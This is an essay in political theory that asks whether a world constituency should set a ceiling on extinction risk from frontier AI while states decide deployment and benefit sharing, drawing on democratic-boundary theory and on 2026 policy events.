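# Dividing decisions about frontier AI between a world constituency and national ones

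## What a decision about frontier AI consists of, and whom each part affects

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do that work. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead; Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such systems. In 2023 the chief executives of the three leaders signed a statement, now the epigraph of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly everyone who would die in such an extinction has no say in what these companies build. To give them a say, one proposal would have the whole world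 decide how much extinction risk to run and leave most of the rest to states.

The parts of a decision about frontier AI are easier to see in an example. A company plans to train a system more capable than any before it. Some experts think there is a small chance, say one in a hundred, that the project will kill everyone. Others think this is fantasy. The company expects large profits, and if the system works, hospitals, banks and armies in many countries will want it. The country where the company is based, its host state, has about 340 million inhabitants, roughly as many as the United States, in a world of some 8 billion.

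The one-in-a-hundred chance is an illustrative figure for the arithmetic, and nobody can measure such a number. Real estimates vary enormously. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. That is one person's judgement about AI as a whole, so it gives no figure for a single training run.

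### Four questions inside one decision

Whether the company should go ahead looks like a single yes-or-no choice. It contains at least four questions, and they fall on different people.

One part of the decision is the risk ceiling, the highest extinction risk that developers may run. If the one-in-a-hundred estimate is right, the project's expected toll is 80 million deaths, about 3.4 million of them in the host state. So about 96% of the expected deaths would be among people who cannot vote there. The gains from a high ceiling are much more concentrated, going mainly to the company, its investors and a host state that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, though a patient anywhere might benefit from a drug that arrives ten years early.

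A strict limit on frontier AI can also harm people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. In its analysis, if nations refuse to sign and the danger is real, humanity dies out. If they halt, each nation risks forgoing economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and falling behind any nation that stays outside the treaty. The decision-makers are the heads of government of the nations that develop frontier AI. People elsewhere, such as a farmer in Bolivia, could die as a result of the decision but have no part in making it.

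Even those heads of government do not set the ceiling now. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, finds that a small number of private firms make the most consequential choices (what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, when to release it). Outsiders have little influence over these choices. Independent evaluators, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, can look and warn but cannot stop anything. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House Accord promising internal controls on models during training, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that these promises are voluntary and that the president spoke of corporate "self-policing". In the running case, then, the ceiling is whatever risk the company's managers will accept.

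The release decision determines who gets the system once it is built. The developer can keep it in-house, sell access to it, share it with a few partners or publish it for anyone to copy. A wide release benefits customers and the developer. Misuse can harm people anywhere, and a partial release leaves those without access at a disadvantage.

Until 2026, American firms mostly drew that line themselves, but that year the main host state began to draw it too. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks developers to give agencies 30 days with a new system before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the agencies are to decide which systems the framework covers based on their cyber capabilities, without considering a model's chance of ending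 humanity. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic announced that the government had told it to cut off every foreign national, inside the United States or out, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the two models off for all customers. The directive was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, as the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

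The government had acted on a report that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that neither it nor Anthropic explained what the company had changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request.

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of this administration, calls the result a licensing system in all but name, even though Trump's order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar complaint in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the executive has kept the ability to block or withdraw models without a statute defining when it may do so. Congress may still pass one. Representatives Josh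 Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make National Security Agency review compulsory before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. With or without that bill, a foreign hospital that wants the new system depends on a company and a government that have no obligation to it.

Local deployment is the use of an existing system within one country under that country's rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that most of the decisions frontier AI touches will happen in banks, hospitals, insurers, factories and ministries. The people who gain and lose are mainly the patients, borrowers, workers and job applicants of the country concerned. Their governments have real power over local deployment, and most binding AI law comes from states or, in the case of the EU's AI Act, a union of states. The United States has no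 comprehensive federal law on AI use, but Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) cites more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures, as well as state laws already in force, such as one in Illinois on the use of AI in recruitment. Of the four questions, this is the one where the people who decide and the people affected come closest to being the same, except when a country uses the system on foreigners, as armies do.

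Benefit sharing is the distribution of income, access and know-how from frontier AI, within and between countries. Hardly anyone decides it directly. The income goes to shareholders and employees, and the host state taxes some of it. People elsewhere get what they can pay for and what the host state allows to be exported. Chesterman lists benefit sharing among the larger open questions and notes that India gave it prominence when it hosted the international AI summit. The states with the most to ask for have been the least involved in AI governance. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that the rich G7 countries were each party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

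### Who has a claim to a say

The all-affected principle is the usual explanation of why it matters that the people who decide are different from the people who bear the result. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. The idea goes back at least to Roman private law, which had the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

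Taken literally, the all-affected principle is unworkable, because almost every decision affects almost everyone a little, and the whole world would end up voting on everything. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) answers this objection by counting only fundamental interests, those that bear on a person's ability to develop and govern her own life, and by giving people a stronger claim the more a decision affects those interests. Someone who loses her home has a large claim, while someone who misses a film because the cinema is full has a negligible one. Having a say also doesn't always require a vote, since people can exert influence through advocacy groups, lawsuits and protest.

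A person's stake in a decision is how much she stands to gain or lose from it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to stakes, and that caring intensely about an issue entitles nobody to extra power. On their view, equal votes suit the special case of roughly equal stakes, which fairly describes most national elections. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, would set the weight of each person's vote separately for each decision. Whether to run separate electorates on these lines is a further dispute. One person's stake can vary a great deal from question to question. In the running case, a nurse in Nairobi has as much to lose from the risk ceiling as the company's chief executive, but next to nothing at stake in how Illinois regulates hiring software.

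Extinction is unusual among the harms a government might impose on foreigners because it would reach everybody, and everyone would lose their life. A polluted river, by contrast, harms the people downstream, and a trade war harms exporters. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning, the natural arrangement for extinction is therefore one equal vote for each person alive. I would be cautious about extending this to the gains, as the arithmetic of the running case already suggests.

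People's stakes in the ceiling on risk are close to equal only in what they could lose. A chief executive and a nurse lose the same thing if the gamble on frontier AI fails, but the chief executive gains far more if it succeeds. Someone with a fatal illness might also reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

Nobody can be compensated for an extinction afterwards. When a dam floods a valley, the state can pay the villagers, and if it pays too little they can sue or vote the government out. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay, sue or vote, so any compensation for bearing the risk has to come before the risk. Control also has to come beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it in advance. International institutions have usually come about after crises. Chesterman observes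 that major change in the global order requires one, as the League of Nations required the First World War, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

The main rival to the view that being affected earns a say is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom a state's laws bind. On that principle, most foreigners have no claim in the running case, because the host state doesn't command them to do anything and only allows a company to endanger them. This looks like a weakness in the principle. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct it sympathetically but conclude that it might best be treated as a subset of the all-affected principle.

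*Who Should Decide?* (2024) presents a harder challenge, using an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A woman's choice of husband deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to vote on it. At most, she should be sensitive to their feelings. On this argument, the fact that a decision affects people bears much more on how it should be made than on who should make it. A host government could therefore give full weight to foreign lives and still keep the decision for itself.

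It could, but the analogy fits poorly, because the suitors want power over someone else's life, whereas the foreigners in the running case want power over a threat to their own. A government that answers only to its own voters also has little incentive to count the deaths of foreigners, who would make up 96 per cent of the dead. The objection seriously weakens the all-affected principle as a rule for every decision, but it does little to weaken the case for using it when the risk is extinction. The chapter's more general claim, that the right decision-maker depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible, still holds, though a world electorate has not yet been shown to be feasible.

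### The proposal

Under the proposal, a world constituency of all living people, acting directly or through representatives, sets the risk ceiling, which binds every developer and every host state. Each state decides local deployment and benefit sharing at home by its own procedures. Where income or know-how crosses a border, states decide by agreement with one another.

In the running case, the world constituency votes on how much risk to allow, not on the company's plan. If the limit is one in ten thousand and the accepted estimate for the project is one in a hundred, the company may not begin, even if the host state's voters want it to. If the limit is one in fifty, the project meets the world's limit, but the company's own government can still be stricter. Once the system exists, Kenya decides whether its hospitals may use it, and the host state decides how to tax the profits. This division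 would take from host states a power that the most important of them does not want to give up. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The proposal differs from delegation to an expert agency because it changes who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Gottheimer bill, the National Security Agency would examine models, but the American electorate would stay in charge, because Congress would have given the agency that job and could take it away. The proposal would also need an agency of some kind to estimate the risk of each project, but that is a technical task, unlike deciding how much risk to accept.

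Ordinary federalism is a closer comparison, because a federation also gives some matters to a central government and others to its member states. But it does so inside one country, whose citizens share a constitution and whose courts can rule on where the boundary lies. American states and the White House disagree about who may regulate AI, and they have institutions that can settle the dispute. If the world constituency and a host state disagreed about whether a rule concerned extinction or only local use, no court would have authority over both unless the proposal's designers created one.

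The proposal also differs from what international bodies already do. Scholars use the term "regime complex" when many international bodies with overlapping mandates deal with the same subject, and Chesterman describes AI governance this way, with mostly non-binding norms. Nobody planned these overlaps, whereas the proposal would deliberately assign each question to one set of people and make the answer on the ceiling binding.

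Three of the four questions have now been assigned, but release is hard to place. Giving more people access to a dangerous system can increase the extinction risk, which is a reason to let the world constituency decide. But a world body that chose which systems may leave the developer would also be choosing what Kenyan hospitals can buy, and local deployment was supposed to be Kenya's decision. Access to systems is also, by definition, part of benefit sharing, which is a reason to leave release to states. It is less clear which states should decide, because a country can refuse a system that others offer but cannot admit one that the host state withholds, unless the developer has already published it.

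Leaving release decisions to the host state is the arrangement that existed in June 2026, when one government's directive ended foreigners' access to two models overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets that episode as quietly moving the question of access from open politics to national security. The later rules are no easier for outsiders to judge. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that by 13 October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and other governments could not tell whether it would stop American developers from sharing their models with them.

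## Giving each issue its own electorate

A hospital in Nairobi that cannot find out whether Washington will let it buy a new system has no vote in Washington, and neither does a nurse there who would die if the system's training went catastrophically wrong. The proposal would give the nurse a vote on the danger, and would let Kenya decide what its hospitals may do with systems that already exist. This is issue unbundling, which means putting questions usually settled together, by one vote or one government, to separate decisions. The argument for it has four steps:

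1. People should have a say in a decision in proportion to their stake in it.
2. A decision about frontier AI has several parts, which affect different people.
3. One electorate for all the parts therefore gives some people too much say and others too little.
4. So each part should have its own electorate, made up of the people it affects.

In the running case, 96% of humanity has no say in the risk ceiling if the host state decides everything. If the world decides everything, Kenyans cast less than 1% of the votes on whether Kenyan hospitals may use AI to read X-rays. A mid-sized electorate, such as a continent, would be too small for the first question and too large for the second.

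The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, because a single electorate could also match power to stakes by weighting each person's vote differently on each question, as Angell and Huseby suggest. Separate electorates are a crude version of this, in which each vote has a weight of one or zero. They are easier to run, because officials only have to decide who is affected and don't have to calculate anyone's weight. The argument also assumes that voters have separable preferences, meaning that they can decide one question without knowing how the others will turn out.

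### Four versions of the idea

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, put the all-affected principle at the centre of *After the Revolution?* (1970). He thought it the best general rule for deciding who belongs in an electorate. But a school, a river and a war each affect different people, so applying the principle strictly would require a separate association for each matter. Dahl did not want that many associations. He weighed affectedness against the time it takes to participate in government and the competence that some decisions need and most people lack. He settled on nested governments of different sizes, none of them right for every purpose.

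Ian Shapiro, a political theorist at Yale, takes the principle further in *Democratic Justice* (1999) and *The State of Democratic Theory* (2003). He would define a separate electorate for each decision, instead of following the usual practice of defining a people once and letting it decide everything. People whose basic interests are at stake would have the strongest claims to a say. Critics object that nobody can agree on who is affected. Shapiro replies that people also disagree about who is a citizen, and that courts hearing negligence suits already distinguish real injuries from frivolous ones. The comparison with courts works better for a car crash than for extinction risk, because negligence suits concern harm that has already happened.

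The philosopher Thomas Pogge's version is the closest to the AI proposal. In "Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty" (1992), he argues for dispersing sovereignty vertically, so that people govern themselves through political units of many sizes, from the neighbourhood to the world, and no one unit dominates as the state does now. He holds that everyone significantly and legitimately affected by a decision should have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it. Pogge wants decisions made in small units where possible, but he thinks some matters, including the control of weapons of mass destruction, need a central authority. The risk ceiling fits easily into that category. His scheme would change far more than the AI proposal, which takes one power from the state and leaves the rest in place.

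In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger propose providing public services through what they call functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each would do one job, such as running schools or supplying water, over whatever area suited that job. It could tax its members, who could vote on its policies or leave and join a competitor. They point to Switzerland, where some school communes are separate from the ordinary municipality.

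Much of the appeal of their design comes from the right to leave. A town that dislikes its water district can join another one, but Kenya cannot escape the risk of human extinction by leaving a jurisdiction. Competition between jurisdictions could work for local deployment, where a country might watch how its neighbour's hospitals use AI and copy their rules. For the risk ceiling, people would have to rely on their votes alone.

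All four versions need some body to take the decision, and often none exists. Fung, in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, observes that even perfect elections would leave citizens with little influence over the companies and foreign states whose actions affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, calls these people a latent constituency and argues that the principle helps to identify them. Where no collective agent is responsible for an effect, he thinks people should create one, and he counts the Paris climate accords as a step towards this. On this view, the people endangered by frontier AI already form a constituency but lack an institution.

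### How a general election loses the minor issues

A second argument for unbundling applies even when everyone affected already has a vote. Policy on a particular question can still end up far from what most voters want, because each has only one vote for a candidate who will decide many questions. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, give three reasons why this happens and show how a separate ballot helps.

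In the model, two parties each put up one candidate. Voters disagree about how much the government should spend, the prominent issue, and about whether to adopt some regulation, a minor one. A majority wants the regulation. The winner follows his or her own views on both issues. Some people vote more or less at random, so the candidate with more support will probably win but might not.

One cause of the drift is a minority that cares intensely about the minor issue. Here is an illustrative electorate of 100 people, leaving out the random voters:

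| | Want the regulation | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Want more spending | 35 | 15 |
| Want less spending | 35 | 15 |

The 70 who want the regulation care more about spending and vote on that. The 30 who oppose it vote on regulation whenever the candidates differ over it. If both candidates oppose the regulation, the election splits 50 to 50 on spending. If the high-spending party instead nominates someone who supports the regulation, it loses its 15 opponents of regulation to the other party and gains nobody, because the 35 supporters on the other side still want less spending. It then trails 35 to 65. The low-spending party would lose just as many votes by switching, so both parties oppose the regulation and it does not pass, even though 70 people in 100 want it.

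A party could escape by changing its position on regulation and copying its rival's position on spending. The parties would then differ only on regulation, and the party that changed would probably win. But Besley and Coate assume that its members care most about spending, and that they would not give up their position on it to win.

Policy on the minor issue can also differ from what most voters want because of who picks the candidates. The majority inside each party chooses a nominee who shares its view of the regulation, and voters who are thinking about spending don't punish the party for it. If one party's insiders favour the regulation and the other's oppose it, whether it is adopted depends on which party wins on spending. The remaining cause is interest-group money. A group that opposes the regulation can help whichever candidate agrees with it, and in the model both parties then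 nominate candidates who oppose it.

Besley and Coate then let any citizen put the regulation on the ballot at a small cost. People cast one vote for a candidate and another on the regulation, so they can support the regulation without giving up their preferred level of spending. In the example, the regulation faces a straight vote of 70 against 30. According to the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), the probability that the regulation becomes law equals its probability of winning a straight vote, whichever candidates the parties choose. If the two probabilities differed, some citizen would gain by calling a ballot.

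The appendix shows that when the majority is large enough to be sure of winning an initiative, there is an equilibrium in which both parties nominate supporters of the regulation and nobody needs to call one. The ballot helps less against a well-funded interest group. It raises the majority's chance of getting its way from zero to something above zero, but the group's spending on the ballot campaign counts against that improvement.

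Politicians seem to behave as the intense-minority account predicts. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2021) finds that American senators vote according to their own preferences on gun control, the environment and reproductive rights early in their terms, but move towards single-issue minorities as re-election approaches. Because the shift follows the electoral calendar, it probably doesn't reflect a change in their convictions.

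The best evidence on separate ballots comes from the regulation of utilities such as electricity. Some American states elect their regulators. In others, politicians appoint them, so voters judge regulation along with everything else those politicians do. Using data on many states over time, Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, found more pro-consumer policies in the states that elect their regulators. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because states chose their own systems, and a state whose voters distrust electricity companies may be more likely both to elect its regulators and to keep prices down.

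Extinction risk could easily be a minor issue in the model's sense. Prices and jobs might decide a presidential election in the host state. Seventy percent of voters might want a lower ceiling and never get it, because the other 30% work for AI companies or own shares in them and vote only on that issue. A referendum on the ceiling would help that majority.

A separate ballot would not help the nurse in Nairobi, because she still could not vote in it. Besley and Coate's model supports separate votes on separate issues, but it keeps the same electorate for all of them and doesn't address whether the voters should differ. If most Americans would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk to stay ahead of China, a referendum in the United States would approve that risk. Besley and Coate also judge an outcome by whether the majority wants it and give no extra weight to a minority with more to lose, which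 fits awkwardly with the premise that people with more at stake should have more power. To justify a world electorate, the proposal has to rely on the claim that people outside the host state are affected and are entitled to vote for that reason.

### Who counts as affected

That claim may imply too much. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, read consistently, gives everyone a vote on everything. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs the argument and accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

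Suppose a council must either build a road, which would affect only Ann, or do nothing, which would affect only Bob. If the right to vote belongs to the people whom the decision actually affects, then Ann alone should have voted if the council builds, and Bob alone if it doesn't. Nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over. The sensible solution is to include everyone whom any of the available options might affect, so that Ann and Bob both vote.

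But the repair has no obvious limit. The council could have spent the road money on a clinic, or sent it abroad. Any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so practically anyone might have been affected by practically any decision. Goodin accepts this result and concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made.

This would send every part of the decision about frontier AI to the world constituency, leaving none to national ones. The world would still vote on the risk ceiling, as the proposal intends. But Kenya's health ministry could have spent the price of an X-ray system on vaccines for Somalia, so Somalis would also get a vote on the X-ray system, and by the same reasoning so would Peruvians.

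Goodin admits that nobody could run such a system and asks what feasible arrangement would come closest to it. Lagerspetz doubts that the question has an answer. There is no agreed measure of closeness, and if the whole world cannot decide something, it doesn't follow that a state is the next-best body to do so, since the reasons against a world decision may also apply to a state's. This matters for the release of new systems, the part of the decision that fits worst into the proposal. If a world vote on each release proved impractical, that alone would not be a reason to leave releases to the host state.

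Goodin also thinks that including too many people does no harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and another million vote on it. The million have nothing at stake, he argues, so they will vote at random, about half each way, and the 1,000 will still decide the result. Lagerspetz objects that real people vote out of prejudice, from mistaken ideas of their interests, or because they dislike how others live. The objection is strong, because even a small bias among the million could outvote the 1,000. If the million split 51 to 49, the margin is 20,000 votes, twenty times the size of the affected group.

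A world vote on Kenyan hospitals would therefore harm Kenyans, so the proposal needs a definition of "affected" that covers extinction but leaves decisions about Kenya's hospitals to Kenya. Several people have tried to provide one.

Warren's account is the most useful here. He too counts only fundamental, or essential, interests, and gives people a stronger claim to a say the more a decision affects those interests. He argues that this avoids Goodin's conclusion, which depended on treating every effect as giving an equal entitlement to a say. Everyone has an essential interest in staying alive, but a Peruvian has none in Kenyan X-ray software. Warren also imagines separate political regimes for single issues, which answers the worry that a wider electorate must absorb the smaller communities inside it. He notes that democracies already sort people by how an issue affects them, for example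 by providing schooling to school-age children and cancer treatment to people with cancer.

Giving each issue its own electorate is difficult because somebody has to decide which interests are essential. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* (2011) argues that any list of essential interests rests on a disputable theory of interests, which makes the choice of electorate as political as the decision itself. It cites an exchange about abortion in which Iris Marion Young wanted women alone to control policy on reproductive rights. Brian Barry replied that whether an issue affects only one group is in dispute, and that everyone may take a side. The same dispute would arise whenever a host state claimed that a rule about AI safeguards was domestic policy.

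Extinction is the easiest case for Warren's test, since every serious theory of interests includes survival. People would mostly disagree about whether a given project carries the risk at all. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) brings that question into the definition of the electorate. It would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This excludes the far-fetched chains of effects that are a problem for Goodin's version, because Kenya's ministry can hardly foresee a consequence for a particular Peruvian.

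Hultin Rosenberg's rule has two awkward results in the running case. First, foreigners get a vote if extinction is a foreseeable consequence of the project but may get none if it is a fantasy, so the experts' dispute about the risk becomes a dispute about who may vote on it. Second, the rule defines the electorate of a state as a whole. If it admits the nurse in Nairobi to the American electorate, it seems to give her a vote on every decision the United States makes, including its income tax, whereas the proposal gives her a vote only on the ceiling.

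Goodin has since described something closer to the proposal. "Proximity Principle, Adieu", his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), starts from the idea that people should govern themselves together with those who live nearby. He argues that nearness was only ever a proxy for how often, deeply, widely and certainly people's lives interact, and that it has become a poor one. Distant people should, in his view, have a vote in a state whose laws affect them in enough of these ways. If only some of its laws do, they may have a claim to vote on those laws alone, and he points out that federal systems routinely divide authority by subject.

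In Goodin's chapter, a separate principle of decentralisation keeps other matters local, since under it higher levels of government do only what lower levels cannot or perhaps will not do. He uses the all-affected principle to settle who should vote, and decentralisation to settle how high up a decision should be made. The four-step argument is meant to settle both questions by affectedness alone. With Warren's restriction, this may work for the clear cases, the risk ceiling and the hospital's X-rays, but affectedness gives no clear answer for release, which falls between them.

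Using the all-subjected principle instead would not protect national control either. Goodin notes that states already claim the power to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so under the principle those foreigners should vote on at least those laws. The principle would therefore give them a vote on minor decisions but not on decisions about frontier AI that could kill them.

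Giving each issue its own electorate leaves open who assigns the issues. In *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, Perry argues that people have to settle together who belongs to a political community, what it may decide, and where its decisions apply. Deciding that all living people belong to the world constituency settles only the membership. Someone must still decide whether "extinction risk" covers the theft of a model, or the publication of one that could help to make a pathogen.

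*The boundaries of transnational democracy* treats redrawing boundaries for every issue as too burdensome, and considers applying the all-affected principle to the rules that allocate decisions instead of to the decisions themselves. For AI, everyone would vote once on what the world constituency may decide and who settles disputes about it. The Nairobi nurse would then not need to vote on each new case. This suits the proposal better than choosing a new electorate for each issue, but it makes the first vote extremely important, because a badly drawn rule could last for decades.

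### What overlapping governments have cost

The United States has tried something like Frey and Eichenberger's scheme on a large scale. Besides cities and counties, the 2022 Census of Governments counted about 39,500 special districts, which run single services such as water, parks, libraries or fire protection, and about 12,500 independent school districts. Christopher Berry, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reported in *Imperfect Union* (2009) that such districts together spent more than all the country's city governments, and that many Americans lived under a dozen or more local bodies at once.

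Berry traces the problem to a shared tax base. A parks district that raises its property tax by $50 a household pleases park users, who are the people who follow its elections. The library district does the same for readers. The districts all tax the same homeowners, but none of them is accountable for the total bill. Economists call this a common-pool problem, and the standard example is a fishery where the boats together catch more than the stock can sustain.

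To test this, Berry compared American counties in "Piling On" (2008), relating the number of overlapping governments to the size of the local public sector. Counties with more overlap collected more revenue, and the effect amounted to roughly 10% of local revenue. Some of the difference could reflect demand, since counties whose residents want more services may also create more districts. But the theory behind single-purpose governments predicts that they will be more efficient, and higher taxes are some evidence against that.

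Low turnout seems to be much of the reason. Special-district elections often fall on their own dates, and turnout is often below 10%. Those who do vote include the people with the most to gain from the service, such as its employees and heaviest users. A separate ballot was supposed to free the majority from the intense minority, but here the minority decides because the majority doesn't vote.

This is reasonably consistent with the findings about elected regulators. In Besley and Coate's study, separate elections work by letting voters judge a candidate on regulation alone, but that helps only if ordinary voters take part. American states that elect their utility regulators mostly do so at general elections, when people are already at the polls. Giving an issue its own vote appears to work when people don't have to make a separate trip to cast it.

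The tax problem applies only loosely to AI. The proposal would create one new body instead of dozens, and that body would cap a total, whereas the overlapping districts have no such cap. Low turnout is a more serious worry. A standing assembly that dealt only with the risk ceiling would be a single-purpose government, and AI developers would follow its elections far more closely than farmers in Bolivia would. Holding the vote on the ceiling on the same day as national elections, in the countries that have them, would be a cheap way to reduce the developers' advantage.

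## The case for deciding issues together

Under the proposal, every living person gets one equal vote on the risk ceiling. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher at the University of Arizona, doubts that equal votes in a worldwide body would usually be fair, even if its decisions affected everyone who voted. He thinks people's power over a decision should depend on their stake in it, which is nearly the same premise held by people who want a separate electorate for each issue. But he defends the ordinary state, where one electorate decides almost everything.

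### When an equal vote is fair

Christiano sets out the argument in Oxford University Press' *Case Study* (2019), which accompanies a textbook on political theory. He imagines an assembly much like the one the proposal would need. Each member would represent a million people, which comes to about 6,500 members, and the assembly would legislate on a few issues and leave the rest to national parliaments. His case against it has five steps:

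1. Democracy is valuable because it treats people as equals.
2. An equal vote treats people as equals only if they have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues that they decide together.
3. Inside a modern state, people's stakes in the whole set are roughly equal.
4. Across states, they are not.
5. So equal votes in a global assembly would not treat people as equals.

Equal votes can be fair across a whole set of issues but unfair on a single one. Suppose a fisherman and a teacher live in the same country. On an illustrative scale, fishing quotas matter 9 to him and 1 to her, and school budgets matter 1 to him and 9 to her. Each has 10 at stake overall, so equal votes across both issues are fair. In a vote on quotas alone, the teacher would have as much power as the fisherman over something that barely affects her.

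Defenders of separate electorates would leave the teacher out of the vote on quotas, or give her vote less weight. Christiano's arrangement is roughly fair without anyone having to measure her stake, which is a practical advantage.

The third premise is based on what modern states do. They run the courts, schools, roads and much of the economy for everyone in their territory, so nearly all of each person's fundamental interests depend on nearly all of everyone else's. Christiano calls a group in this position a common world. He doesn't think the whole world is a common world. Trade makes up 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others, and most countries trade mainly with their neighbours. In a global assembly on trade, people with little to lose would have as many votes as people whose jobs depended on the result.

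### Groups that always lose

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, defines a persistent minority as a sizeable group that never, or almost never, gets its way in votes. This usually happens where a society divides into groups with few preferences in common, and one of them can win without compromising. The minority can vote but has no means of affecting the law. Christiano thinks the assembly then loses its authority, because it no longer treats everyone as an equal.

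Christiano thinks persistent minorities would be likely in a global assembly, since the regions of the world have different problems and interests. But he notes that minorities in different countries might join forces and win. James Madison also argued in the *Federalist Papers* that a larger republic can make it harder for one faction to dominate. States have protected minorities, with mixed success, through federalism or by requiring the main groups to agree. Christiano doubts that such protections would develop worldwide, partly because global civil society is weak.

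In an assembly that decides only one issue, the same minority can lose every vote. Suppose 60% of its voters want a risk ceiling of one in a thousand and 40% want one in a million. If nobody changes their mind, the 40% always lose, and they have no other issue on which they could win. In a national parliament, someone who loses on taxes may still win on schools.

Christiano's remedies are to give the group partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Self-government can work for land or language, but not for extinction risk. A group that wanted less risk could not escape the risk others took, and a group that opted out to take more would endanger everybody. A supermajority rule would help the cautious side. If raising the ceiling took two-thirds of the votes, the 40% could block it, but then people who wanted a higher ceiling could always lose.

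### Trading votes

A minority can also win on what it cares about most by giving way on something else. This is vote trading. Here is an illustrative assembly of three equal blocs voting on two measures, with the gain or loss to each bloc:

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | +8 | −2 | −2 |
| Measure 2 | −2 | +8 | −2 |
| Both pass | +6 | +6 | −4 |

If each bloc votes in its own interest on each measure, both measures fail by two to one. If A and B promise to support each other's measure, both pass, and the assembly as a whole gains 8. Political parties do something similar when they combine promises to different groups in one manifesto.

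Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, describes a looser version, spread over time, in which people who give up a position they feel strongly about to reach a widely supported result expect others to do the same for them later. She thinks this takes some solidarity, meaning that people give weight to each other's interests for their own sake.

Representatives elected to decide a single issue cannot trade concessions on it for gains on another. Kenya's representatives might accept a slightly higher risk ceiling in return for cheap access to medical AI, but American representatives could not offer that access in an assembly that dealt only with the ceiling. Governments could still strike such bargains by treaty.

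Trades can also do harm. If each measure's opponents lost 5 instead of 2, A and B would still gain 3 each by trading, but C would lose 10, and the assembly as a whole would be worse off than if both measures had failed. Similarly, two powerful blocs might trade a higher ceiling on extinction risk for a concession on tariffs, and a farmer in Bolivia would bear the extra risk and receive nothing.

Vote trading also gives more power to people who care intensely, whether or not they have much at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that intensity entitles anyone to extra power, and in Besley and Coate's model it lets a determined minority defeat a regulation that most voters want. AI companies' shareholders would be keen to trade, but so would people who fear extinction, and they might get a lower ceiling than they could win in a straight vote. On the whole, vote trading is a good reason to decide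 fishing quotas and school budgets together, but a weaker reason to include a lethal risk to third parties in the same bargain.

### Why the state might set the limits

Song, a political theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a conclusion close to Christiano's from a different starting point. She argues that democracy is more than a method of voting. It requires political equality, which means equal rights and liberties and a real opportunity to use them. Poverty, ignorance and a sense of futility all take that opportunity away. She gives three reasons for making the electorate match the state:

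- The state secures people's rights, and can reduce the inequalities that stop people from using them.
- It is where most people have developed the trust and solidarity that make them willing to take part in politics and to help pay for the poor.
- Its territory gives representatives a known set of people to answer to.

She thinks an electorate of everyone affected does badly on these points because it would be too large and too unstable. If each decision had its own electorate, people would argue about who could vote instead of what to do, and representatives would hardly know whom they represented.

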